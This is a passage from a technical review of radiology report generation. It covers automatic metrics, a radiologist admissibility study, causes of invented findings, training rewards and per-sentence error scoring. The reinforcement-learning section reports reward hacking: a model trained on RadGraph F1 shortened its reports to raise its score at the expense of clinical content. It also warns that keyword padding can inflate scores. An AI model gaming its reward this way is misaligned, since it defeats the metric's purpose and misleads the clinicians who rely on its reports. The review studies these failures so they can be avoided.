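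Predicted errors = 1.642 − 0.559 × BLEU − 0.526 × RadGraph F1

Both inputs are measured in standard deviations from the average. A report with average scores is therefore predicted to have about 1.6 errors, and one that scores a standard deviation better on both is predicted to have about 0.6. A lower RadCliQ score is better, although some studies reverse the sign.

The leaderboard in *ReXrank* (2024) uses eight metrics and ranks models by RadCliQ by default. RadCliQ's single predicted error count is convenient for ranking, but it doesn't show a developer what went wrong. Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *GREEN* that it is hard to interpret. It also shares the weaknesses of its four inputs. None of them responds strongly to a change from "right" to "left", and a weighted sum can't recover information they have lost.

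### Language models as evaluators

GREEN uses a language model to compare the two reports and list the errors. The model receives both texts and the six ReXVal categories. It lists the clinically significant and insignificant errors in each category, followed by the findings that match. A program then extracts the counts and calculates:

GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + significant errors)

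If nothing matches, the score is 0. Insignificant errors have no effect.

In an example from the paper, the reference report places an abnormality in the "upper middle right field" of the lungs, and the candidate report places it in the "upper dorsal right field". The evaluator counted this as one significant location error and the other three findings as matches, which gives a score of 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75.

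By the same rule, the sample draft has one matched finding, the absence of a pneumothorax. On the lenient reading, it has three errors: the missed enlarged heart, the effusion on the wrong side and the invented comparison. If all three are significant, the score is 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.25. Putting the effusion on the correct side would give two matches and two errors, doubling the score to 0.50. On the strict reading, which also counts the opacity as a false finding, the same correction would raise the score from 0.20 to 0.40.

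This calculation assumes that the evaluator detects the wrong side. Ostmeier and colleagues used GPT-4 to annotate 100,000 pairs of chest X-ray reports, then trained a smaller open model with 7 billion parameters to produce the same kind of analysis, so that hospitals could run it without sending patient data elsewhere. The smaller model was particularly inaccurate on location. Its count of significant location errors differed from the radiologists' average by 0.21 per report, compared with 0.13 to 0.16 for individual radiologists.

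The formula also treats all significant errors alike and counts routine normal findings as matches. A draft that correctly lists nine normal findings and misses a tension pneumothorax would score 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.90. The original prompt is also inconsistent, because the model must identify false and missing findings but evaluate only findings that appear in both reports.

RadFact, which Bannur and colleagues introduced with MAIRA-2, checks one sentence at a time and needs no list of error types. A language model first splits both reports into sentences with one finding each. A second model, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, then decides whether each sentence follows from the other report. This gives two scores:

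Logical precision = draft sentences that the reference supports / all draft sentences

Logical recall = reference sentences that the draft supports / all reference sentences

Low precision suggests hallucinations, and low recall suggests omissions. In the sample, the reference supports only one of the draft's four sentences, the one about pneumothorax, so precision is 1/4, or 0.25. The draft supports only one of the reference's three sentences, also about pneumothorax, so recall is 1/3, or 0.33. Correcting the side in the draft would double both scores.

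RadFact credits a sentence only if the report it is compared with supports every detail. "There is persistent consolidation in the left lung base" supports "Left basilar consolidation is present", but not the reverse, because the second sentence leaves out "persistent". A draft sentence that correctly reports a pneumothorax but gets its change over time wrong therefore receives no credit. RadFact also doesn't record how serious an error is, and it can't detect contradictions within a report because it checks each sentence separately.

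The splitting step can drop false claims before they are scored. Bannur and colleagues told the model to leave out speculation and interpretation, and in a test on MIMIC-CXR reports this removed over 96% of mentions of pneumonia. If a draft wrongly suggests pneumonia, that claim may never reach the second model.

The table shows how the hand-calculated scores change when the only correction is to move the effusion to the right side. The GREEN scores use the lenient reading.

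| Metric | Sample draft | With the effusion on the correct side |
|---|---|---|
| CheXbert F1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| GREEN | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| RadFact precision | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| RadFact recall | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The metrics also differ in how they treat the invented comparison. CheXbert has no label for change, so removing "has improved since the prior study" would not affect the score. *A Review of Longitudinal Radiology Report Generation* (2025) says the common metrics generally overlook changes between exams. But GREEN has two categories for these changes, and RadFact keeps statements about change when it splits a report.

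### How well the metrics match radiologists' error counts

Researchers usually test a metric by checking whether it ranks the ReXVal candidates in the same order as the radiologists' error counts. Ostmeier and colleagues measured the agreement with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. GREEN scored 0.63, RadCliQ 0.61, RadGraph F1 0.57, ROUGE-L 0.56 and BLEU 0.35. Bannur and colleagues reported 0.59 for RadFact.

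The gap between GREEN and RadCliQ is too small to show which is better, and the test probably favors RadCliQ. *FineRadScore* (2024) notes that RadCliQ's developers fitted it to part of ReXVal and kept only 40 pairs for testing, whereas the comparison by Ostmeier and colleagues used all 200, including those RadCliQ was fitted to.

The total number of errors that GREEN's evaluator found agreed with the radiologists' error counts with a tau of 0.79, close to the 0.81 that Ostmeier and colleagues reported among the radiologists. The two values are close partly because the test consists of error counts. When two radiologists chose between pairs of drafts, the GREEN score predicted their choice 62% of the time and the error count 57% of the time, but there were at most 100 pairs, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

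GREEN is also much less accurate outside chest X-rays. On 15 pairs of abdominal CT reports, which had an average of 9.2 significant errors, its count was off by an average of 5.3. Further training on reports from other types of scan reduced this to 3.1.

The ReXVal radiologists compared only texts, so these results can't show whether a metric would agree with a radiologist looking at the X-ray.

### The CLARITY study

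Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, compared 14 metric variants with the judgments of radiologists who checked draft reports against the images. They started with the first exam of each of the 293 patients in the official MIMIC-CXR test set. MedGemma, a medical vision-language model with 27 billion parameters, wrote ten drafts per exam from the frontal X-ray, any lateral view and the reason for the exam.

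Two board-certified radiologists reviewed 970 drafts for 97 of these exams. They had the images, the reason for the exam and the original findings section, but were told not to assume the original was correct. They rated the original in the same way as the drafts.

The rating scheme, CLARITY, has 12 categories: diaphragm, pleural effusion, pneumothorax, mediastinum (the central part of the chest), heart silhouette, congestion, pneumonia, lung opacity, bones, soft tissue, abdomen and foreign material. For each category, the radiologist marked the report as correct, incorrect or missing the finding, and the category as relevant or irrelevant for that patient. A report is admissible if every relevant category is correct.

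The sample draft would be inadmissible if the radiologist considered either the heart or the effusion relevant. If a draft left out harmless wear in the spine, the radiologist could mark the bones as "missing" but irrelevant, and the draft could still pass. The scheme has no category for comparisons with prior exams, so if a draft described a real finding as "improved" without any basis, the error might go uncounted.

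The radiologists judged 39.4% of the drafts admissible. The researchers calculated each exam's share of admissible drafts and its average score on each metric, then used Spearman's correlation to measure how closely the two rankings of exams agreed. Spearman's correlation also runs from −1 to 1 but isn't directly comparable with Kendall's tau. They reversed the sign of RadCliQ so that a higher score was better on every metric.

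| Metric | Correlation with admissibility | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GREEN | 0.700 | 0.562 to 0.798 |
| RadCliQ-v1 | 0.479 | 0.295 to 0.630 |
| RadCliQ-v0 | 0.476 | 0.288 to 0.630 |
| BERTScore | 0.467 | 0.282 to 0.624 |
| FORTE, pooled | 0.432 | 0.247 to 0.586 |
| RaTEScore | 0.402 | 0.212 to 0.572 |
| CheXbert similarity | 0.386 | 0.181 to 0.565 |
| FORTE, degree | 0.383 | 0.208 to 0.536 |
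| RadGraph F1 | 0.372 | 0.180 to 0.540 |
| BLEU | 0.273 | 0.060 to 0.461 |
| FORTE, impression | 0.235 | 0.016 to 0.445 |
| FORTE, feature | 0.229 | 0.026 to 0.399 |
| FORTE, landmark | 0.135 | −0.068 to 0.310 |
| CheXbert F1 | −0.126 | −0.339 to 0.093 |

(FORTE compares four types of keywords and comes from research on brain CT reports. The researchers made the pooled version themselves.)

GREEN had the strongest correlation by a clear margin. Kontogeorgis and colleagues think this is because it separates significant errors from insignificant ones, much as CLARITY does with relevant and irrelevant findings. That seems plausible, since RadCliQ nearly matched GREEN on ReXVal, where both were tested against the total number of errors. But GREEN's correlation of 0.700 still leaves about half of the variation in the ranking unexplained.

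The study found no sign of a useful relationship between CheXbert F1 and draft quality. The confidence interval includes zero, so the result doesn't show that higher scores indicate worse drafts. This matters because earlier studies had used CheXbert F1 to decide which drafts were acceptable when setting thresholds by conformal prediction. CheXbert similarity, which uses the same labeling model, reached 0.386, so the labeling model may be less of a problem than reducing each report to a set of positive labels.

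The radiologists also judged 30 of the 97 reference reports (30.9%) inadmissible, although they may have judged some of these too harshly if they didn't have the earlier exams.

The study has several limitations. All the drafts came from one model and all the exams from one hospital's dataset. The 97 exams were those the radiologists finished in the time available, not a random sample. The paper doesn't report how often the two radiologists agreed, and the disagreements in ReXVal suggest that agreement could be low. The metrics did not include RadFact.

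Averaging over the ten drafts for each exam also limits what the correlations can show. A metric can correlate well by separating easy exams, where most drafts are admissible, from hard ones. The averages don't show whether it can rank the ten drafts for the same exam, which it would need to do to choose the best draft for a single patient.

### Choosing a metric

GREEN is the metric with the best evidence for comparing chest X-ray models during development, and its list of errors helps developers see what to fix. It takes about 3.75 seconds per pair of reports on one high-end graphics processor, or about one second per pair when it processes several at once.

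RadFact is slower, at about 17 seconds per report on four processors, but it shows which sentences have support, and researchers need that information to study confidence scores. Its separate scores for precision and recall also show whether a change to a model reduced hallucinations but increased omissions.

CheXbert F1 is still useful for finding which abnormalities a model tends to miss across a large test set. The labeling model processed 190,460 report impressions in about 18 minutes, so it can cover collections that GREEN would need days to process. CheXbert F1 is a poor basis for accepting or rejecting individual drafts. RadGraph F1 captures more detail and gives the same result every time, but small differences in wording affect it. RadCliQ works for a leaderboard, where a single number is enough.

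Kontogeorgis and colleagues recommend that, whichever metric researchers choose, they also have radiologists check a smaller set of drafts against the images. A high score doesn't guarantee that a draft is correct or safe. Drafts that copied the reference reports word for word would get the best possible CheXbert F1 and GREEN scores, but the CLARITY radiologists would have rejected them for 30 of the 97 exams.

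These metrics also can't check a draft for a new patient, because no radiologist has written a reference report yet. In *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models*, Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2025) trained evaluators that compare a text with its source material instead of a reference. The training raised the average F1 for classifying texts as safe or unsafe from 66.2% to 82.8%. Because such an evaluator reads only text, it could check an impression against the findings section, but not the findings against the X-ray.

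## Why models invent findings, and what changes in training achieve

Automatic metrics can measure how many errors a model makes, but not where they come from. Researchers have proposed four main causes and several changes in training to address them. Experiments support some of these causes much better than others.

| Proposed cause | Remedies | Evidence for the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Training reports mention prior exams the model can't see | Edit the reports, penalize such sentences, or supply the prior exam | Tested: changing the training inputs changes how often drafts invent comparisons |
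| Common phrases outweigh the image | Give diagnostic words more weight | Partly tested: models often make little use of the image, but the reason is unclear |
| Training rewards likely text, not correct text | Reward drafts that agree with the reference report | Partly tested: a different objective improves scores on automatic metrics |
| Rare findings have few examples | Reward rare findings more, or retrieve similar cases | Plausible: models miss rare findings more often, but they may also be harder to see |

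### Comparisons with exams the model never saw

Radiologists usually have earlier exams to consult, so a model trained on their reports learns to write comparisons even when it has no earlier exam to compare against. Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022), in *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, searched MIMIC-CXR for 18 keywords that usually signal a comparison, such as "unchanged", "prior" and "stable", and found at least one in 76.3% of reports. The share of reports that actually make a comparison is somewhat lower, because phrases like "degenerative changes" also contain a keyword.

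One remedy is to remove the comparisons from the training reports. Ramesh and colleagues estimated that having GPT-3 rewrite every sentence in the dataset would cost $92,000. Instead, they used 103 hand-edited reports to train and test a smaller language model that labels each word "keep" or "remove". This model reduced the number of keywords by 68%.

Deleting words doesn't always leave a useful sentence. A reader can't tell from "Heart size is stable" whether the heart is normal, so the medical annotators who prepared the test set had to replace such sentences with a description of the heart. The software could only delete words, and it sometimes left fragments such as "The cardiomediastinal and hilar contours."

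Ramesh and colleagues then retrained an existing system on the edited reports and called the result CXR-ReDonE. Its accuracy improved only slightly, with its best RadGraph F1 rising from 0.108 to 0.111. The researchers didn't count how many invented comparisons remained in its output. The system picks existing reports or sentences that seem to fit the image rather than writing new text, so removing comparisons from the collection directly removes them from the output. A model that writes its own sentences might not benefit as much.

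Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, tested such a model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of texts, a preferred one and a rejected one. The researchers selected 19,806 MIMIC-CXR reports that were likely to contain comparisons and had GPT-4 edit them, so that "Consolidation has worsened" became "Consolidation is present". The edited version was the preferred text and the original was the rejected one. Training then minimized this loss:

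Loss = −log σ(β × [log(P(edited) / P₀(edited)) − log(P(original) / P₀(original))])

P is the probability the model now assigns to a report, and P₀ is the probability it assigned before this training. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant, here 0.1. The loss falls as the edited version becomes more probable relative to the original.

Most lines are the same in both versions, and the standard loss can penalize a model for harmless lines in the rejected text. Banerjee and colleagues therefore added a weight, γ, for lines unrelated to prior exams. At γ = 1 all lines count equally, and at γ = 0 only lines that refer to prior exams count. They also trained a model on the edited reports with ordinary fine-tuning instead of DPO.

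| Model | Lines citing a prior exam, per report | RadCliQ (lower is better) | Reports with a major error, by expert review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 1.34 | 1.39 | 64% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on edited reports | 1.28 | 1.01 | 61% |
| DPO, γ = 1 | 0.42 | 1.34 | 64% |
| DPO, γ = 0.5 | 0.28 | 1.42 | 85% |
| DPO, γ = 0 | 0.39 | 1.36 | 70% |

DPO reduced the invented comparisons by a factor of 3.2 to 4.8. The version with the fewest invented comparisons also had the most reports with major errors, 28 of 33 compared with 21 before DPO. Some of that difference could be chance in such a small sample, but it suggests that suppressing one kind of error can make others worse. Standard DPO looks safer because it removed about two-thirds of the comparisons without increasing major errors.

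Banerjee and colleagues conclude that better data alone isn't enough and that the DPO loss is necessary. Their experiment doesn't settle this, because GPT-4 removed only about 60% of the references to prior exams from the training reports. By their keyword count, the edited reports still averaged about 1.2 lines mentioning a prior exam, close to the 1.28 that the fine-tuned model wrote. The model may have reproduced the rate in its training data, and fully cleaned reports might have worked much better.

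A third remedy is to give the model the prior exam. Bannur and colleagues tested several versions of MAIRA-2 on 2,181 MIMIC-CXR exams that had one. They withheld the prior image and report, the comparison section, or all three. The table shows the percentage of drafts that still made a comparison.

| Withheld when the model wrote the draft | Trained with these inputs | Trained without them |
|---|---|---|
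| Comparison section only | 71.2% | 86.4% |
| Prior exam only | 72.9% | 82.8% |
| Both | 38.6% | 75.8% |

With every input available, 85.6% of drafts and 91.8% of reference reports made a comparison. The researchers changed the training inputs and kept the rest of the model's design the same, so the large gap when both inputs were missing is good evidence that the training inputs are a cause. But a 38.6% rate of comparisons is still high for a model with nothing to compare.

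The table also shows how strongly MAIRA-2 depends on text cues. When it had only the comparison section, it made comparisons in 72.9% of drafts, even without access to the exam listed there. The technique section had a similar effect on mentions of the lateral view. When the model had the lateral image but not the technique section, it mentioned a lateral view in 61.2% of drafts, compared with 35.6% of the reference reports. Banerjee and colleagues also included the comparison section in their prompts when there was one, so it may have led to some of the comparisons they counted.

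If a hospital has the prior exam, supplying it is the best of these remedies, because doctors need to know whether a finding has changed. It also made MAIRA-2's drafts more accurate. The reference report supported 52.6% of the sentences the model wrote with the prior exam and the comparison section, and 45.5% of those it wrote without them. DPO is more useful for a model that can only accept the current exam.

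### When common phrases outweigh the image

Next-token training gives every word the same weight. For a reference report with T tokens, the loss is the average

Loss = −(1/T) × Σₜ log P(wₜ | input, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

A model that has learned to write "There is a small left pleural effusion" but has to guess the side does badly on only one word out of seven. That word may matter more to the patient than the other six. Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* that this kind of training favors frequent wording and neglects rare but important findings.

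Lu and colleagues also showed that much of the diagnosis depends on a small share of the words. Hiding the 10% of tokens that most influenced CheXbert's labels gave a label-change rate of 32.7%, compared with 16.4% for hiding a random 10%.

If stock phrases influence a draft more than the image does, removing the image should make little difference. *Learning Entity-Informed Token Weights for Local Vision-Language Pretraining in Chest X-rays* (2026), which introduces a model called CheXLoc, tests this on 2,347 MIMIC-CXR exams. The test replaced each X-ray with a blank image and measured the change in 1/RadCliQ, where higher is better. CheXLoc's score fell by 0.434, while the other models' scores fell by only 0.019 to 0.235. Several models wrote a normal report for the blank image.

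A small drop can also mean that a model's drafts were already poor, so the ranking doesn't measure image use alone. The absolute scores are more informative. CheXLoc scored 1.226 with the real X-rays, so it scored about 0.79 with blank images, which is higher than MAIRA-2's 0.694 with the real ones. A draft can evidently score fairly well on this metric just by resembling a typical report.

Swapping images is a more specific test. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked eight open systems yes/no questions about findings, mostly whether a particular finding was present. They then replaced the X-ray with another patient's. If the new X-ray had the opposite label for that finding, a system that had answered correctly should have changed its answer.

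LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered "yes" to every question regardless of the image. Mistral-Small-4 changed 15.0% of its correct answers when the label was the opposite and 13.6% when it was the same, so its changes had little to do with the finding. Four other systems did use the image, but when the label was the opposite, they changed only 48% to 60% of their correct answers and kept the rest, which were now wrong.

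Language habits cannot explain all of these unchanged answers, because one of the four systems has no language model. It is a simple classifier that uses only features of the image, and it still kept about 40% of its answers. Some of the errors must therefore come from poor recognition of the findings, which can happen even when a model uses the image.

Other tests support the same conclusion. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) reports that models can give the same answer after the abnormality is erased. In *CheXthought* (2026), researchers covered part of each X-ray and counted how often models still reported the hidden finding. The rate varied between models and was lowest, at 4%, for the researchers' own model.

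These experiments show that models can produce plausible answers and reports with little information from the image, but not that next-token training is the reason. To test that, researchers would need to train the same model with different objectives and repeat the blank-image test on each version.

The usual remedy is to give important words more weight. CheXLoc learned to match words in reports to regions of the image, with initial weights of 2.0 for observations and negations and 1.5 for anatomy and words about change. It had the largest drop in the blank-image test, but it also differs from the other models in size, design and training data, so the weights may not be the reason. In a cleaner comparison, Lu and colleagues gave extra weight to the words that most influenced CheXbert, and F1 rose slightly, from 0.507 to 0.516.

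### Rewarding correct reports instead of likely ones

Reinforcement learning lets researchers score a complete draft instead of the probability of each word. The model writes a draft, a program compares the draft with the reference report to calculate a reward, and training makes drafts with high rewards more likely.

Miura and colleagues applied this to factual errors in 2021. As Ramesh and colleagues describe, one reward measured how well a draft covered the medical entities in the reference, such as "effusion". Entity matching alone can't distinguish "effusion" from "no effusion", so a second reward added an entailment model, which judges whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it.

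In 2022, Delbrouck and colleagues based a reward on RadGraph's entities and relations. The reward has three versions. The simple version compares only the entities, the partial version also checks whether each entity has a relation, and the complete version checks the type of relation and the entity it points to. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) averages the three versions into one reward.

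Many recent studies use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of drafts for the same X-ray, and each draft i gets a reward Rᵢ. The program then calculates how far each reward is from the group's average:

Advantage of draft i = (Rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose four drafts get rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. Their advantages are −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Training makes the words of the last draft more likely and those of the first less likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point.

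Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, used this method to improve RadVLM, a chest X-ray model with 8 billion parameters. They generated eight drafts per image and compared four rewards, including GLEU, a word-overlap metric similar to BLEU.

| Reward | CheXbert F1 (micro) | RadGraph F1 | GREEN | Average length in characters |
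|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary fine-tuning) | 49.0 | 19.0 | 29.1 | 207 |
| RadCliQ | 57.0 | 25.8 | 32.7 | 171 |
| BERTScore | 56.5 | 23.9 | 33.1 | 206 |
| GLEU | 56.0 | 25.3 | 33.7 | 209 |
| RadGraph F1 | 34.1 | 20.1 | 23.5 | 93 |

Three of the rewards improved every metric. Training on RadGraph F1 cut the reports to less than half their length and made them much worse on CheXbert F1 and GREEN. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose.

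The formula helps explain why the reports became so short. Gundersen and colleagues used the complete version of the reward, which counts an entity only if its relations match too. By a hand count, the sample draft from the earlier sections has 12 entities, of which 5 match the 7 in the reference. The F1 is 2 × 5 / (12 + 7) = 0.53. Shortening the draft to "Pleural effusion. No pneumothorax." raises the F1 to 2 × 3 / (3 + 7) = 0.60, because all three remaining entities match. This removes the draft's false statements, but also any mention of the heart and of the effusion's size and side.

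In general, adding an entity raises the expected F1 only if its chance of matching is more than half the current score. Stock phrases such as "no pneumothorax" easily meet this threshold, but a detailed description of an abnormality often doesn't, because the finding, wording and relations all have to match.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the other three rewards raised RadGraph F1 by more than the RadGraph reward did, at least on the more lenient version in the table. Very short reports therefore weren't the best way to score well, but they were probably an easy improvement early in training. Once all eight drafts for an exam are short, none of them earns an advantage for including more detail, so further training does little to make the reports longer. The study doesn't test this explanation, but it fits the results.

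Combining several measures makes this shortcut harder. A short draft may score well on RadGraph F1, but the other scores that RadCliQ combines tend to fall when a draft omits most of the reference's content. RadCliQ still rewarded brevity to some extent, since the drafts shrank from 207 to 171 characters. Schwartz and colleagues found that radiologists count more errors in longer reports, with a rank correlation of 0.546, so a reward that predicts error counts can improve just because the model writes shorter reports.

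GREEN has the opposite weakness. It counts routine normal findings as matches, so a longer draft can score higher without being more useful. Gundersen and colleagues suspect that length partly explains the higher GREEN scores for BERTScore and GLEU.

Another problem with RadGraph F1 is that a model can raise it by filling a report with medical keywords, as Guo, Tahir and Wang (2026) warn in *REVA-PO*. They used BLEU-4 as the reward instead, because it varied less and generally moved in the same direction as the clinical metrics. At fixed intervals, they also reset the model to the version that had scored best on a separate validation set, to keep unwanted patterns from building up.

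A mixed reward also has to measure the findings developers care about. In *EditGRPO* (2025), rewarding only RadGraph F1 and RaTEScore lowered the macro-averaged CheXbert F1 on IU-Xray from 5.3% to 3.6%. Adding CheXbert F1 to the reward raised that score to 6.1%.

Lu and colleagues used CheXbert F1 as the main reward and obtained one of the largest gains, raising F1 on MIMIC-CXR from 0.385 after ordinary fine-tuning to 0.516. They needed only 20% of the training exams for the reinforcement learning stage. To select these exams, they had the model write ten drafts per exam and favored exams where the drafts disagreed about the findings. When all the drafts in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. This happened in 35.5% of groups with the full dataset and 16.9% with the selected exams.

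OraPO, a 2025 method, handles the same problem differently. When all of a model's drafts for an exam fail, OraPO uses the reference report as the preferred text and a failed draft as the rejected one, much as DPO does.

The gain that Lu and colleagues report came mostly from fewer omissions. Recall, the share of positive findings in the reference report that the drafts included, rose from 0.386 to 0.614. Precision, the share of the drafts' positive findings that were also in the reference, rose only from 0.441 to 0.493, so the method did much less to reduce hallucinations. About half of the positive findings in the improved drafts still had no match in the reference.

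Using CheXbert F1 as both the reward and the test is also a problem. Kontogeorgis and colleagues found no useful relationship between that metric and radiologists' judgments of draft quality. Lu and colleagues trained one version of the model on all the data and another on 20% of it. Both reached a CheXbert F1 of 0.516, but the first scored 0.311 on GREEN and the second scored 0.258. Training on less data therefore did harm that CheXbert F1 alone does not show.

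It's also unclear how much a reward's clinical content matters. GLEU compares only words, yet using it as the reward improved RadVLM's CheXbert F1 almost as much as using RadCliQ did. Guo and colleagues reached a CheXpert F1 of 0.506 with BLEU-4 as the reward, close to what Lu and colleagues got by rewarding the diagnostic labels directly. Much of the benefit may come from scoring whole drafts rather than from the choice of metric. These gains are all on automatic metrics, so radiologists would need to check the drafts against the images to show that false findings have become less common.

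### Rare findings and reports borrowed from other patients

A model trains on many more examples of clear lungs than of rib fractures. This probably contributes to omissions. In HalluCXR, models missed about three-quarters of fractures, but fractures can also be hard to see on a chest X-ray. A convincing experiment would vary only the number of training examples of a finding, and none of the studies discussed here did that.

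General rewards seem to help common findings most. With the RadCliQ reward, RadVLM's micro-averaged CheXbert F1 rose by 8.0 points, but the macro-averaged score, which gives more weight to rare findings, rose by only 2.9.

Some researchers therefore give more credit for rare findings. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* describes a reward that gives extra weight to under-represented findings and parts of the body. But extra weight doesn't always help. In *EditGRPO*, adding a bonus for correctly reporting rare conditions to the mixed reward slightly lowered macro-averaged F1, from 6.1% to 5.5%.

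Retrieval systems search a collection for reports of similar cases instead of relying only on what the model has learned. CXR-ReDonE converts the X-ray and each stored report into lists of numbers, and chooses the report whose numbers best match those of the image. It can also assemble a report from individual sentences. It can therefore use existing wording for unusual findings if the collection includes them.

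FactMM-RAG uses the retrieved report as an example for a model that writes its own text. Its developers used RadGraph to find pairs of training exams with similar findings, and trained a search model to match such exams. For a new X-ray, the system finds a similar exam and adds its report to the writing model's prompt.

A retrieved report was written about another patient, so it can be wrong about this one. In an example from Ramesh and colleagues, the reference report describes a catheter that enters through a neck vein and ends in the middle of the right atrium, a chamber of the heart. The report that CXR-ReDonE retrieved places the tip higher, where a large vein meets the atrium, and describes a feeding tube that the reference doesn't mention. Each statement may have been true of the patient it came from, which makes the mistake hard to spot from the text alone.

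A model that writes its own text could check the retrieved report against the image, but it may not. *ModaLens* (2026) tested how a medical model, MedGemma-27B, answered questions about 3,199 MIMIC-CXR cases when researchers swapped the X-ray for one from another exam. The swap changed 20.94% of the answers when the prompt contained no report, but only 4.26% when it included one. The report in this test came from the patient's own exam, so relying on it was often reasonable. A model that relied as heavily on a retrieved report would copy another patient's findings.

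The same risk applies to a patient's own prior report, which may describe an effusion that has since cleared. Developers who add any report to the prompt should test whether the drafts still change when the image changes.

Guo and colleagues avoided borrowed text by using a separate classifier to predict which of 14 findings an X-ray shows. During fine-tuning, they added the positive labels to the prompt to reduce missed findings. These labels can't introduce details such as another patient's feeding tube, but a false label could still lead the model to describe a disease that isn't there.

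### Medical training or general reasoning

Researchers also disagree about what kind of model hallucinates least. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim et al., 2025) found that general-purpose models often did better than medically specialized ones, and that step-by-step reasoning helped. Kim and colleagues argue that reasoning ability matters more than medical fine-tuning. However, much of their evidence comes from text-only tasks, where the model is given the facts in words, while a model drafting a radiology report must first recognize them in an image.

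Experiments with chest X-rays give more support to specialized training. Gundersen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model, on chest X-ray data, which raised its GREEN score from 21.9 to 29.1. Reinforcement learning alone raised the score only to 25.8, and the two together raised it to 32.7. Having the model also write out its reasoning before the report made almost no difference, with a score of 32.9.

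The model in that study learned to reason by training on examples that another AI model had written after seeing the correct answer. Better examples, perhaps from radiologists, might have helped more, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from reasoning. But it shows that longer reasoning isn't a substitute for training on X-rays.

Medical models aren't necessarily more accurate than general-purpose ones. In the image-swapping study by Lotfinia and colleagues, the general-purpose Gemma-4-26B answered 68.8% of questions correctly, compared with 58.2% for the medical model MedGemma-1.5-4B and 47.9% for LLaVA-Med-7B. Gemma is several times larger than the two medical models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of medical training.

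The simple image classifier in the same study can't reason in words, but it uses features from an image encoder trained on chest X-rays. On questions about whether a finding was present, it had the highest balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on present and absent findings) of any system, at 68.5%. On a separate set of 200 cases, two radiologists answered 86% and 82% correctly, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%. For chest X-rays, improving how well models recognize what is in the image would probably help more than improving how they reason about it.

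## Scoring how likely each statement is to be wrong

Because better training still leaves many errors in drafts, researchers have developed several ways to score how likely each statement is to be wrong.

The methods for computing such a score differ in how much access they need to the generator, the model that wrote the draft. *ReXTrust* (Hardy, Kim and Rajpurkar, 2024) describes three levels of access. Black-box methods use only the generator's text. Gray-box methods also use the probability it gave each token. White-box methods use its hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of detection methods, points out that white-box methods suit open models better than models that a company offers only over the internet, because they need these internals.

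| Source of the score | Access needed | What raises the risk score | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability or entropy | Gray-box | Hesitation between words | Errors in wording the model finds highly probable |
| Agreement across drafts | Black-box | Claims that change from draft to draft | Errors that every draft repeats |
| Classifier on hidden states | White-box, plus labeled examples | Internal patterns that accompanied errors in training | Errors from a generator it wasn't trained on |
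| Text-only verifier | Black-box, plus labeled examples | Sentences that are often wrong in similar text | Plausible sentences that don't fit the image |

All four methods score only the sentences in the draft, so they can't flag findings that it simply leaves out.

Most studies compare methods by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong sentence gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

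### Token probability and entropy

The scores that require the least computation use probabilities the generator already computes. One such score is the average negative log-probability of a sentence's tokens, which has the same formula as the next-token training loss. It is high when the model assigned low probabilities to the words in the sentence.

Another is entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the candidates for the next token:

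H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is zero when one candidate word has all the probability. A program can average the entropy over the sentence, or take the highest value so that a single doubtful word isn't averaged out by many certain ones.

Entropy reflects uncertainty about wording as well as about facts. In the earlier sampling example, the text "Pleural effusion is" continued with "absent" (67%), "small" (24%) or "large" (9%). The entropy there is 0.83, using natural logarithms, and the uncertainty is about the patient's condition. For an obviously enlarged heart, the model might write "The heart is enlarged", "Cardiomegaly is present" or "There is cardiomegaly", with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25% for the first word. The entropy is higher, at 1.08, although all three sentences state the same fact.

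Hardy and colleagues tested entropy on chest X-ray reports generated by the MedVersa model, and it reached an AUROC of 0.736. A more elaborate method, which tries to discount alternatives with the same meaning, did worse, at 0.654.

Wording matters much less when the answer is only "yes" or "no". In *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) asked yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays and then rephrased them. Entropy predicted which answers would change, with an AUROC of about 0.82 on two datasets. Among the 80% of answers with the lowest entropy, the error rate was 3.3%. These results don't carry over to free-text reports, where one sentence can have many correct versions.

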